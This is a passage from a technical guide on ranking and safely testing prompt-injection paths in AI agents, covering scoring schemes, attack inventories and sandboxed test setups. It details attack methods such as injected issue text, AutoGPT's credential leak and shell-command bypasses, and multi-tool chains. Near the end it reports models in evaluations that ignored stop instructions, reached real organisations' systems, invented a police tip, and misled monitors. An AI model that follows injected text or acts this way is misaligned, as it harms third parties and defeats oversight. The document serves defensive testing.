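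Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. In its main example, an attacker tries to make an email assistant forward someone's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real data (removing B), or have a person check each draft before it goes out (restricting C). Meta acknowledges that the human check fails if people approve drafts without looking.

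Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state. An injection that relabels someone else's issue, as in Google's example workflow, changes state but steals no data, so it falls outside Willison's trifecta.

The labelling workflow clearly has properties A and C, but its file doesn't settle B, so the answer under Meta's rule is unknown.

These rules are useful for designing an agent because they identify something to remove. They are much less useful for deciding what to test first, because a rule can't rank agents when it gives the same result for nearly all of them. Neelou and colleagues found the trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents they scored, including every agent in eight of their ten classes. The exceptions were one general assistant and one data-engineering agent.

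The 98% figure is also imprecise because the report defines the third property in three ways. It is outbound action in the summary, the ability to execute tools in the detailed findings, and a channel for sending data out in the scoring method. An agent that can run tools on a closed network would meet the second definition but not the third. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* calls the assessment independent, but a security vendor, Adversa AI, leads the project. The broad finding still seems plausible, since most businesses would have little use for an agent that can't read outside text, can't see private data or can't act.

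A scanner can learn more from these rules by applying them to each path instead of the whole agent, because an agent with all three properties may have some paths that end in a harmless command and others that end in an outgoing email. AIRQ also makes sensible use of the trifecta by giving any agent with all three properties an attack-surface score of at least 4.8 out of 10, which other factors can raise. A scanner could similarly test every path with all three properties and use a finer measure to decide the order.

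### Confidence weights

Agent Audit, a scanner for Python agents and their configuration files, gives each finding a confidence score. As Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, explain, a finding inside a function that an agent can call as a tool starts at 0.90, and one in an ordinary function starts at 0.55. Other adjustments follow, and the final score determines the label:

| Score | Label |
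|---|---|
| 0.92 or more | BLOCK |
| 0.60 to 0.92 | WARN |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | INFO |
| Below 0.30 | SUPPRESSED |

A finding in a tool starts as a warning, while a finding in the same code elsewhere starts as information. The higher starting score makes sense because a model can choose the tool's inputs.

If Agent Audit detects a step that cleans or checks the input, it multiplies the finding's confidence by 0.20. With no other adjustment, the confidence of a finding in a tool drops from 0.90 to 0.18, and Agent Audit suppresses the finding. This is reasonable for a step that reliably neutralises the input, such as keeping a value separate from the text of a database query. But the same multiplier applies to isinstance(), a Python function that checks only a value's type. A malicious sentence would pass a check for text, so such a check should lower a path's rank only slightly.

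Confidence is an estimate of whether a finding is real, but exposure also depends on how much harm the finding could do. The labelling workflow's prompt-to-script path, for example, would deserve high confidence despite its minor effect.

### Composite scores

OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, is meant to measure severity. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The calculation starts with a rating under CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, and then accounts for ten features of agents that can amplify a flaw, along with a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. A path that nobody has confirmed won't have a published CVSS rating, so a reviewer would have to estimate one first.

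OWASP's caveat about ordinal scales applies to almost every scheme of this kind. Numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order, so a 4 for network access is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding or multiplying these numbers treats the gaps between them as meaningful, so two paths with nearly equal totals may not be nearly equal in risk.

AIRQ's overall score has a more basic problem for this purpose. With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defence controls, the formula is:

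AIRQ Score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher AIRQ score is better. The score is meant to show how much capability an organisation can reasonably adopt, so it rises with the possible damage. For agents with an attack surface of 5 and no defences, the formula reduces to B/2, where B is the blast radius. An agent with a blast radius of 9 scores 4.5, which AIRQ labels medium risk, and one with a blast radius of 4 scores 2, which it labels critical. A scanner that tested the lowest scores first would start with the agent that can do less harm, so only the separate factors are worth borrowing.

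### Ranking five paths

For testing, a simpler measure is probably better: the estimated chance that an attack succeeds, multiplied by the harm if it does. The chance has three parts:

p = d × m × g

Here d is the chance that the outsider's text reaches the model, m is the chance that the model follows it, and g is the chance that no guard stops the result. Exposure is p × H, where H is harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale has to be proportional, so a harm of 40 is forty times as bad as a harm of 1.

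The table ranks five paths, two from the labelling workflow and three invented. All the numbers are illustrative guesses, including those for the labelling workflow.

| Path | d | m | g | p | H | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue to the labelling agent's tools | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Email to a support agent that can send out customer records | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 90 | 1.8 |
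| Project member's comment to an agent that publishes releases | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Web page to an agent that edits public documentation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Issue to the command that changes labels | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |

An attack through the label command is by far the most likely to succeed, but it ranks last because wrong labels do so little damage. The release agent ranks third, even though an attack through it could do the most damage, because the attacker would first need to be a project member or take over a member's account.

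The support agent's only guard is a reviewer who must approve every outgoing message. The table assumes that the reviewer misses one malicious message in ten, which gives the path an exposure of 1.8. If a busy reviewer misses half, exposure rises to 9.0 and the path moves to the top of the ranking. The path overtakes the labelling agent's tools once the miss rate passes about 22%. If the reviewer misses only one in twenty, exposure falls to 0.9 and the path drops to fourth. The workflow definition doesn't contain enough information to choose confidently between these rates.

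It would therefore make sense to test the approval step early, even though its path ranks second. The team could show reviewers some harmless test messages and count how many they approve. That would probably improve the ranking more than guessing again. Learning more about the label command is unlikely to change its rank much, because its exposure can't exceed 1.

Multiplying the three chances also assumes that they are independent, but an attacker will try to link them. The same injected text can make the support agent write a routine-looking message, which the reviewer is more likely to approve. The estimates also cover only a single attempt, so an outsider who can open issues repeatedly has better odds than the table shows, while one who needs a project member's account may get only one try. A scanner should record the reasons for each estimate so that someone can revise it when these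 assumptions fail.

### Whether the weights predict successful attacks

None of these schemes has good evidence that higher-scoring paths are more likely to be attacked successfully. Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known weaknesses in its benchmark, with six false positives. This is a good result for detection, but it doesn't show that findings marked BLOCK are real more often than those marked WARN. Zhang and colleagues say they calibrated the thresholds empirically instead of deriving them from a formal model.

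AIRQ publishes its weights, so others can at least criticise them, and its thresholds come from the scoring rubric. Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. But this compares two of their own scores, and code execution is part of the blast-radius score, so the result doesn't show that attackers succeed more often against agents with tools.

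AIRQ also raises an agent's attack-surface score when someone publishes an attack on that agent. Confirmed attacks are good evidence, but researchers examine some products more closely than others. Neelou and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat an agent with no published attacks as "unexamined, not safe". The same applies to a scanner's own history, since a type of path may have no confirmed attacks because the scanner always ranked it too low to test.

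There are also few real attacks to learn from. Neelou and colleagues say that confirmed incidents are mostly supply-chain failures, such as compromised packages and connectors, while attacks that lead from an injection to a harmful action come largely from laboratories and security testers. Only one of Cui's 22 behaviours was a confirmed vulnerability, which is far too little data to fit seven weights. For now, the numbers in a ranking are mostly expert judgement, so small differences between them shouldn't decide which paths get tested.

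A team can check its ranking by testing some paths from every part of the list. Suppose a scan produces 500 paths and the team has money to test 50. It could test the top 40 and draw the other 10 at random from the remaining 460. If it tested only the top 50, every confirmed attack would come from the top of the list, so even a bad ranking would look right.

The sample of low-ranked paths should be random because reviewers who pick by hand will tend to choose paths that already look suspicious. It should also cover different kinds of sink, including browser operations and external tools, where AgentSecGraph recovered little, and include some paths that the scanner dropped because it found a guard. Ten failed attacks wouldn't show that the other 450 paths are safe, and estimating what the scan missed takes more work. But a single successful attack on a low-ranked path would be a good reason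 to find out which estimate was wrong and recheck every path that relied on it.

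## Turning paths into a list of testable attacks

A ranked path shows how an outsider's text could reach a dangerous operation. Before testing it, the tester has to decide what the attacker wants, what would count as success and how to observe success without doing real damage. The attack inventory records these decisions, with one entry for each candidate attack.

### What an entry contains

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, describe a pair of AI agents, one that searches a repository for attack paths and one that tries to exploit them. The searching agent passes on each path as a record with six fields:

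- the path type, which is direct if the attacker's text enters through an interface such as a chat box, and indirect if the agent picks it up later from a document or a tool's result
- the entry point, meaning the exact value that the attacker controls
- the sensitive operation at the end of the path
- the places in the code that support the path
- the preconditions for the attack to work
- an optional hint about how to exploit it

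TaintAWI's reports overlap with this. For each finding, Wang and colleagues record the kind of path, the source, the sink, the chain between them and any missing or overly permissive guard. The guard is worth adding to the preconditions so the tester knows what the attack has to get past.

These fields describe a path. To turn it into a test, the inventory entry also needs the attacker's goal, an observable success condition, a harmless substitute for the real harm, and a status.

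In one task from AgentXploit's benchmark, the goal is to read a secret from the machine running GPT Academic, an open-source tool with a flaw that lets outsiders read files they shouldn't see. To avoid putting a real secret at risk, the benchmark substitutes a file containing a random string, known as a flag. The success condition is that the string the attacker recovered matches the one on the target machine, which a verifier checks. A match is good evidence that the attack read the file, because nobody could guess the string.

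In the published example, the attacking agent is also instructed to save the flag in one file, while the verifier's criteria refer to a proof file with a different name. This may only be a slip in the write-up, but in a real scan the mismatch could cause a successful attack to be recorded as a failure. It is safer to generate both the instructions and the check from a single success condition.

Each entry's status starts as "untested" and can change to "confirmed", "not reproduced" or "removed". An entry marked "not reproduced" should include the number of attempts, since three failures are much weaker evidence than three hundred. An entry marked "removed" should include the reason.

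### Two entries for the labelling workflow

The issue-labelling workflow has two paths, so it needs at least two entries. Its path type is borderline between direct and indirect, because opening an issue both starts the workflow and supplies the text. The entries below use "indirect" because the attacker writes to GitHub rather than to the agent.

| Field | Through the agent's tools | Through the label command |
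|---|---|---|
| Path type | Indirect, prompt-to-agent | Indirect, prompt-to-script |
| Entry point | Title or body of a new issue | Title or body of a new issue |
| Sensitive operation | Commands that the agent can run on GitHub's machine | The command that adds labels to the issue |
| Code evidence | The prompt includes the title and body; allow-users admits everyone | The agent's final message becomes the list of labels that the script applies |
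| Preconditions | The agent can reach something secret (unknown); the machine allows outgoing connections (unknown) | The requested label exists in the repository |
| Hint | The issue text sits beside the maintainers' instructions | Neither the schema nor the script checks labels against the permitted list |
| Attacker's goal | Send a secret to an outside address | Give the issue a label it shouldn't have |
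| Success condition | A test server receives the planted token | An issue about a spelling mistake gets the label "safety-check", and clean runs of it don't |
| Harmless substitute | A worthless token and a server that the testers own | None needed in a copied repository |
| Status | Untested | Untested |

The two unknowns in the middle column matter most in that entry. If the testers plant a token where the real agent could never find one, a successful attack shows only that the agent follows injected instructions. They should find out what the real job can reach before they set up the test, and put the token in a matching place.

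The label entry uses an issue about a spelling mistake because "safety-check" is clearly the wrong label for it.

### How much detail a path needs

Two weaknesses in AutoGPT 0.4.2, an open-source agent, show how specific an entry in the list has to be. Liang and colleagues gave the same code to OpenAI's Codex for comparison, and in both cases Codex missed part of what AgentXploit found.

AutoGPT has a tool that copies a code repository from a URL the model chooses. The tool checks that the URL is a valid HTTPS URL, then adds the owner's GitHub username and access key to it and connects. It never checks that the URL belongs to GitHub, so an attacker who can influence the model's choice can have the key sent to their own server.

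None of these steps looks wrong on its own, because a tool for copying repositories has to accept an address and connect to it, and it needs a key to copy private repositories. The weakness becomes visible only when the steps are considered together. The model chooses the address, the rewriting step adds the key, and the tool then connects to that address. AgentXploit recorded all three steps as one path, while Codex opened the right file but moved on to the code for generating images and never reported the problem.

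The full path makes the test fairly obvious. A tester can give AutoGPT a worthless key, steer it towards a test server and check whether the key arrives. An entry that said only "credentials appear in a web address" would give the tester little to work with.

The other weakness is in a tool that runs commands. AutoGPT checks only the first word of a command against its rules, then passes the whole line to the shell, the program that interprets commands. An attacker can exploit this in at least three ways. They can add a second command after a permitted one, use a permitted program that can run code, or start another shell inside the first and give it a forbidden command.

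Codex noticed the weak check but reported only the added command. AgentXploit recorded the other two as separate paths because they have different preconditions and need different attacks. The distinction also matters for the repair, since blocking the characters that separate commands stops the added command but may not stop the other two attacks. All three work because the check examines only one word while the shell acts on the whole line. A proper fix would check the operation that AutoGPT runs, or stop using the shell.

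These records seem to have about the right level of detail for an inventory. Each attack has its own entry, and a root-cause note links the attacks that a single fix should stop. A person has to write or at least review that note. AgentXploit labelled one of its two shell findings "prompt injection" and the other "insufficient validation", so a program that grouped entries by label would have separated them.

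### Fixed catalogues

A team can also fill an inventory without tracing any paths, by running the same set of tests against every agent. *Agentic Radar*, an open-source scanner from the GitHub organisation splx-ai, has a separate command for each approach. Its "scan" command reads the code and draws a graph of the workflow, with its tools and the known vulnerabilities that apply to them. Its "test" command runs the workflow with built-in tests for prompt injection, leaks of personal data, harmful content and fake news.

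The project page doesn't describe any step that turns the graph into tests. The scan command supports five frameworks, including LangGraph and n8n, but the command for run-time tests supports only OpenAI Agents. The owner of an n8n workflow therefore gets a graph but has to find another way to test the workflow.

Users can add their own tests to *Agentic Radar* by writing a name, an input and a success condition in plain language. A language model then judges whether the attack met the condition. This is a convenient way to run some of the attacks derived from paths, but the input goes directly to the agent, so testing text planted in a web page or a stored document would take extra work. A judge that reads the agent's answer could also miss a harmful effect elsewhere, such as a connection to an outside server.

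The open-source scan in Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* adapts its attacks more closely to the agent. The user describes what the agent does and must not do, and a language model generates attack scenarios from that description. For a bank's support agent, the description might forbid giving investment advice and disclosing other customers' data, and the scan would then try to make the agent break those rules. Some of the seven attack generators hold a conversation that gradually becomes more harmful, while others replay harmful requests from public collections. Giskard classes two generators as prompt injection, one of which hides an instruction inside realistic content. The other five mainly try to elicit harmful content.

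The scan communicates with the agent through a single function that takes a message and returns an answer. The models that write and judge the attacks don't see the agent's source code or tools unless these appear in the description or the conversation. For the labelling workflow, the scan could show that an injected issue changes the agent's answer, but it couldn't account for a second job that uses the answer to edit an issue unless the user mentioned that job.

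Giskard's commercial platform has a larger catalogue. *AI Vulnerability Categories* lists 54 probes (Giskard's word for structured attacks) in 11 categories, including 17 probes for harmful content, 13 for prompt injection and six for excessive agency, meaning actions beyond what the agent should do. At least one of the excessive agency probes targets agents with tools, according to Giskard's *Excessive Agency*, so the catalogue covers more than what an agent writes. The probes adapt to the agent's capabilities and input format, according to Giskard's *Vulnerability Scan*, but the categories are the same for every agent.

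A catalogue works on an agent whose code the tester can't read, and it takes little time to set up. It also covers problems with no dangerous operation at the end, such as an agent that reveals its private instructions or gives bad medical advice, which taint analysis would not report. But a catalogue can easily miss an attack that depends on how one workflow's steps are connected, as in Google's example workflow, where the harm came from a valid issue number. Giskard warns that a clean run "is not a certificate", because the scan tries only a sample of attacks and the judge can miss a successful attack or flag a harmless response.

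Catalogue results can also lose detail when a team saves them as tests. Giskard's *Vulnerability Scanning* includes sample code that turns each successful attack into a permanent test. This is a good habit, but the sample gives every test the same rule, that the agent must refuse adversarial or harmful requests. An agent could pass by refusing in its answer after it had already called the wrong tool. A team that copies this code should replace the general rule with a check for the original attack's success condition.

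### Lists derived from paths

A list of attacks built from paths starts with the workflow's own sources and sinks, so each entry specifies where to put the attack and what effect to look for. The list also contains every error in the graph, including paths that don't exist in the actual workflow.

Liang and colleagues checked all five candidates that AgentXploit produced for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Two were vulnerabilities within the benchmark's scope, one was a real security problem outside it, and two were false positives. Five candidates are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the two false positives are a good reason to mark new entries as untested instead of reporting them as findings.

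The two approaches combine well because the graph shows where the attacker's text enters and what it could affect, while a catalogue offers techniques for getting the model to comply. A team could apply a catalogue's prompt-injection techniques at the entry point of each top-ranked path and run the rest of the catalogue once against the whole agent.

### Attacks that need several tools

Some of the most serious paths pass through several tools that are each fairly harmless on their own. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is a reasonable part of the task, but if the search result came from an attacker, the agent has run the attacker's code. Testing the search tool or the file tool alone would not reveal this.

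ChainFuzzer finds such sequences by working backwards from the tools that can do damage. It first searches each tool's code for functions that run commands, execute code, make network requests, query databases or render templates. It counts a tool as a sink only if the tool's input can affect what that function receives, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count.

It then looks for tools that could pass data to each sink. Two tools connect directly if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, and indirectly if one saves data that the other later reads, for example in a file or database. These rules produce many tool sequences that are technically possible but make no sense as a task, so a language model removes those an agent is unlikely to carry out.

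This filter may be too strict for injection attacks, because an agent under an attacker's influence might follow a sequence that no legitimate task would require. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining sequences and judged 183 to be fully correct, but they don't report how many real sequences the filter removed. A scanner could keep the rejected sequences at the bottom of the inventory and occasionally test a few.

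Next, ChainFuzzer uses a language model to write a request that asks the agent to carry out the steps of the sequence in order. ChainFuzzer runs the agent and records each tool call with its arguments, result and any error. If the agent departs from the sequence, the model identifies the cause, such as a file that did not exist yet, and edits the relevant part of the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole sequence five times in a row. In a test on 200 sequences, this repair step raised the share of runs that completed the sequence from 27% to 95%.

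Finally, ChainFuzzer puts the attack in either the user's request or outside material that a tool reads. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the attacker's input and tries again. Each kind of sink has its own success check. For example, a network request attack succeeds if the agent tries to contact an internal address or another address the testers chose.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, all with GPT-5.1 as the agent's model:

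| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools in the 20 applications | 998 |
| Sink tools | 199 |
| Candidate sequences | 2,388 |
| Sequences with a reliable request | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 |

The vulnerabilities were in 19 of the 20 applications. Testing took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens (the units of text that models process), an average of 3.4 hours and six million tokens per application. Most companies can afford that, but ChainFuzzer needs the tools' source code.

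When Wu and colleagues turned off request repair, ChainFuzzer confirmed only 96 vulnerabilities. Without changes to the attacker's input, it confirmed 132. Without the search for sequences, it confirmed 63, the same as the number of vulnerabilities that need only one tool, so this result adds little new information.

These numbers probably overstate the risk from outsiders. In 225 of the 365 cases, the attack was in the user's request, so the attacker has to be someone who can give the agent instructions. The other 140 are closer to indirect injection, but ChainFuzzer had still written a request that led the agent through the sequence step by step. In the labelling workflow, the maintainers wrote the request and an outsider can't change it. A scanner for such workflows should keep the real prompt and test whether the injected text alone can start the sequence. For a general assistant, the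 entry should list the user's request as a precondition, so readers can judge how likely a real user is to make it.

The success check for running commands is also weaker than the others. It requires only that the attacker's text affect a command the tool runs, so text that ended up as a harmless file name could pass. Commands account for 121 of the 365 vulnerabilities, so a stricter check might lower the total noticeably.

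Wu and colleagues also tried the original attack five times on each of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, and it worked in 18% of attempts. Five altered versions of each attack worked in 89% of attempts. The 89% is probably too high for new candidates, because ChainFuzzer had already succeeded against all 100 vulnerabilities. But the original attacks' low success rate is a strong argument against removing an entry after one obvious attack fails.

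### How the list grows and what to remove

Even a small workflow can produce a long list of attacks if a scanner combines every source with every attacker goal and every attack technique. Suppose a team has a general checklist for GitHub workflows with six sources (issue titles, issue bodies, comments, pull request titles, pull request descriptions and branch names) and four attacker goals (mislabel the attacker's own issue, change someone else's issue, run an unrelated command, and send a secret to an outside address). With five attack techniques, that makes 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 entries. At ten runs each, the team would need 1,200 runs for one workflow that sorts bug reports.

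Most of these entries can't work on the labelling workflow or don't need to be separate:

| Step | Sources | Goals | Techniques | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine everything | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Remove sources that never reach this workflow | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Remove the goal that permissions rule out | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Treat the title and body as one source | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Record techniques as ways to attempt an entry | 1 | 3 | – | 3 |

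The workflow starts only when someone opens an issue, and its prompt includes only the title and body, so the other four sources don't apply. The workflow's permissions and its fixed issue number rule out changes to someone else's issue. The title and body enter the same prompt, so they can share an entry, although a tester may still want to try an attack that uses both. The five techniques are different ways to reach the same goal, and rewording one adds another attempt under the same entry. A technique should get its own entry only if it has its own preconditions, as with AutoGPT's nested shell.

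The team should remove an entry only if it knows that one of the entry's preconditions is false. The labelling workflow's entry about sending a secret stays in the inventory because the team doesn't know whether its preconditions hold. If a workflow shares anything with others, the team should recheck even preconditions that seem clearly false. A scanner that looked only at Cline's triage workflow, for example, would have missed the shared cache and removed "publish a release" from the list of goals.

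Entries with the same root cause need different treatment, because they may all work. ChainFuzzer's 2,388 sequences end in only 199 sink tools, an average of 12 sequences per tool. In many cases, a stricter check inside the tool would probably block several sequences. A team can therefore group the entries by sink and start with the easiest one in each group. If that attack succeeds, it confirms the weakness, and the team can test the others later. If it fails, the team should try the rest, since they may avoid whatever stopped it.

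Two entries share a root cause here if one acceptable change would stop both. Restricting the labelling workflow to trusted users would close both of its paths, but it would also defeat the workflow's purpose. The maintainers might realistically fix each path separately, for example by checking the labels for one and tightening the limits on the agent's tools for the other, so the entries belong in different groups.

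The entries a team postponed become useful again after a repair. If AutoGPT's developers had blocked only the characters that separate commands, repeating the original attack would have failed and the problem would have looked solved. Running the other two attacks in the group as well could have shown that it wasn't.

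## Setting up a live test that is realistic and contained

Testing an entry in the inventory requires a copy of the workflow to attack. The closer the copy is to production, the more believable the result, but the more damage a successful attack can do. For example, if the copy holds a working credential and has an open internet connection, an attack can leak that credential. A copy with simulated tools is much safer because the agent's commands never run. But the agent may behave differently, either because a simulated tool returns something the real one wouldn't or because the model detects that it is being tested.

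Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in a simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. The older Claude Mythos 5 did so roughly 80% of the time. In a separate experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of a real incident and made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real. Its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. These models had instructions to attack something, so the percentages don't carry over to an agent that sorts bug reports, but testers still can't assume that a simulation makes a model more cautious.

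A sensible compromise is to keep everything that affects what the model reads and what its guards allow, and to replace anything an attack could use to hurt someone.

### What to keep and what to replace

For the issue-labelling workflow, the test copy could look like this:

| Part | In the test copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A real issue from a separate account | GitHub produces the event in its usual format |
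| Prompt | The original, word for word | Small changes may affect whether an injection works |
| Model and Codex action | The versions that production uses | A different version may react differently |
| allow-users, job permissions, output schema | The originals | They determine what an attack can do |
| Repository | A private copy with the same labels | Wrong labels affect nobody |
| GitHub access token | A token that works only on the copy | The label command needs a working token |
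| OpenAI key | A separate key, outside the agent's container | The agent needs a real model, but not the key itself |
| Other secrets | Marked fakes in the same places | A stolen fake is worthless and easy to recognise |
| Outside services | Recorders | The attack appears to succeed, but nothing leaves |

The workflow file doesn't pin the version of the model or the Codex action, so testers should use the versions from a recent production run, if its logs show them, and record them with the result.

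A private copy also changes who the attacker is. Only invited accounts can open issues in a private GitHub repository, so the attacking account needs an invitation, with read access only. This doesn't affect the labelling workflow, which admits everyone, but a guard that checks the author's relationship to the repository would classify the attacker as an invited member instead of a stranger. Testers can check such a guard separately by replaying a recorded event from a real outsider. They should also look for conditions that name the original repository, because these would skip the job in the copy and make every attack appear to fail.

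The OpenAI key is harder to replace because the agent needs a working key to call the model. The container can hold a fake key in the usual place, while a relay outside the container swaps it for the real one in each request to OpenAI. If an attack steals the fake key, that shows the real one would have been at risk.

Each fake secret should be unique to its run and its location, so that a leaked secret can be traced to its source. Valenza, Costa and Armando (2020) used a similar method in *Never Trust Your Victim* to trace text through security scanners. Their program put random identifiers of 32 hexadecimal characters into a server's replies, then searched the scanner's report for them. The identifiers were too long to appear by chance and contained no characters a browser would interpret as code. A match showed where the text had come from and where it had ended up. A fake secret should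 also have the format of the real one, in case the model or a filter treats that format differently. It must never appear in the injected text, because the agent could then repeat it without having found the secret.

A recorder is a server that stands in for an outside service. It logs each request and returns a plausible reply, so the agent continues as it would in production. For Cline, a useful recorder would be a private package registry that accepted a fake publishing token and stored whatever it received. With copies of both workflows and their shared cache, testers could follow an attack from the issue title to the release without publishing anything publicly.

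### Separating the attacker from the target

The attacking program and the workflow should run in separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and network settings. The attacker's container needs no access to the target beyond the ability to open an issue in the copied repository. If it could also read the workflow's files or write to the recorder's log, an attack might succeed only because of access that a stranger wouldn't have. The verifier should run outside both containers for the same reason.

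Ordinary containers share the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a program escape its container. Containers are probably adequate for an attacker that only sends prepared issues. An attacking agent with a shell needs stronger isolation, such as a separate virtual machine.

Both containers should block all outgoing traffic by default. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends a short list of permitted addresses, enforced by controls that the agent can't reach. The company's testers found that such limits slowed their attacks and made them less reliable. The limits help protect a deployed agent, but they can mislead a tester if only the production machine can connect to any address, because an attack that fails in the test may still work in production. The test network should therefore redirect connections meant for the attacker's address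 to a recorder instead of refusing them.

The label command also has to reach GitHub. A rule that permits all traffic to GitHub is too broad, because an attacker could supply a key to their own repository and have the agent send data there. A safer exception is a relay that accepts only requests about the copied repository and logs each one.

An agent can still leak secrets when its network access is blocked. NVIDIA's testers could often get an agent to reveal credentials in its chat replies even when they couldn't send anything over the network. In the labelling workflow, secrets could also leak through the agent's final message or the job logs, so testers should search both for the fake secrets.

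### Resets, limits and permission

Each run should start from the same saved state. Otherwise, the agent might read an attack in an old issue or use a cached file from a previous run. A reset should restore the repository, caches, stored conversations and agent memory, and create new fake secrets. If an attack depends on something surviving between sessions, such as a poisoned cache, testers should treat the whole sequence as one run and reset only at the end.

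Test keys need a spending limit as well as protection from the agent. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. METR doesn't say that the key came from a test, but a limit on the account would cap the loss either way.

Individual runs also need limits on time, tool calls and model use. Each run in the incidents described below involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, whereas labelling an issue should take minutes. A team could set the time limit at several times the length of its slowest run with harmless input, which leaves time for an attack that takes extra steps.

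The workflow's owner should authorise the test in writing before it starts. The authorisation should list the systems and accounts involved, the permitted actions and network connections, the dates, the person who can stop the test, and whoever is responsible for checking the network. The owner can't authorise testing on other people's systems, so a test that needs a real outside service also requires permission from that service's operator.

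### Evaluations that reached the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) shows what can happen when nobody checks that a test environment is cut off from the internet. Anthropic's models were doing hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the live internet without either company knowing. Models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

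Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The two cases call for different precautions, because stronger isolation would have helped against OpenAI's models, while a connection test could have revealed the open path available to Anthropic's models. Anthropic says the measures that might have prevented its incidents include carefully checking every internet path and monitoring runs live.

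In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Logs are useful for finding out what went wrong, but searching them is a slow and uncertain way to discover that a test environment was open.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Both explanations imply that a test's containment can't depend on what the model believes about its surroundings.

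Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Its new default for hacking evaluations is a sandbox that connects only to the model's API, with the keys kept outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation and monitor each run live. They should also confirm the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when the intended target is offline.

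The guidance also recommends that the prompt state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false. In an injection test, these instructions belong in the attacking agent's prompt. Adding them to the labelling agent's prompt would change the workflow under test, so that agent needs limits that don't depend on it following instructions.

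Live monitors should check actions and network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The model's reasoning can't affect a simple rule that stops the run at any connection to an unlisted address.

Tests other than hacking exercises can also go wrong in this way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases, some of them on US government websites. In one, a model was told to stop before submitting an online form but submitted it anyway, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information,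 but a spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic has since restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some of them offline.

### A check before the first attack

The following check should take an hour or two for a small workflow, and most of it can run automatically before each batch of tests:

1. Open a harmless issue and compare the run with one from production, including the model version, permissions and order of jobs.
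2. From the agent's container, try to reach an outside address that the testers own. Try it by name and by number, and through every tool that can make a connection.
3. Repeat the attempt from the attacker's container and from the machine that applies the labels.
4. Send a fake secret to the recorder by hand and confirm that it appears in the log.
5. Search both containers for real credentials.
6. Use the test token to try to change a second repository that the testers own.
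7. Trigger the time and spending limits on purpose.
8. Reset the copy and confirm that nothing from the earlier steps remains.

The testers need to own the outside address in steps 2 and 3 so they can check whether anything arrived. An error message inside the container doesn't prove that the request was blocked, because a request can get out even if the reply doesn't come back. They should also check for name lookups, which can carry a short secret to an outside server before any connection opens.

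Step 4 matters for accuracy as well as safety. If even a deliberate request can't reach the recorder, you can't conclude anything about the workflow from a failed attack.

Testers also need to check invented names. In one of the July incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a company with a live website. Testers can use a domain they own, or an address ending in ".test", which nobody can register. The ".test" address is safer, but the model may infer from it that it is in a test.

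If the attacking agent has a shell, its sandbox should also be tested. Anthropic advises evaluators to have the model inspect the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

### The scanner as a target

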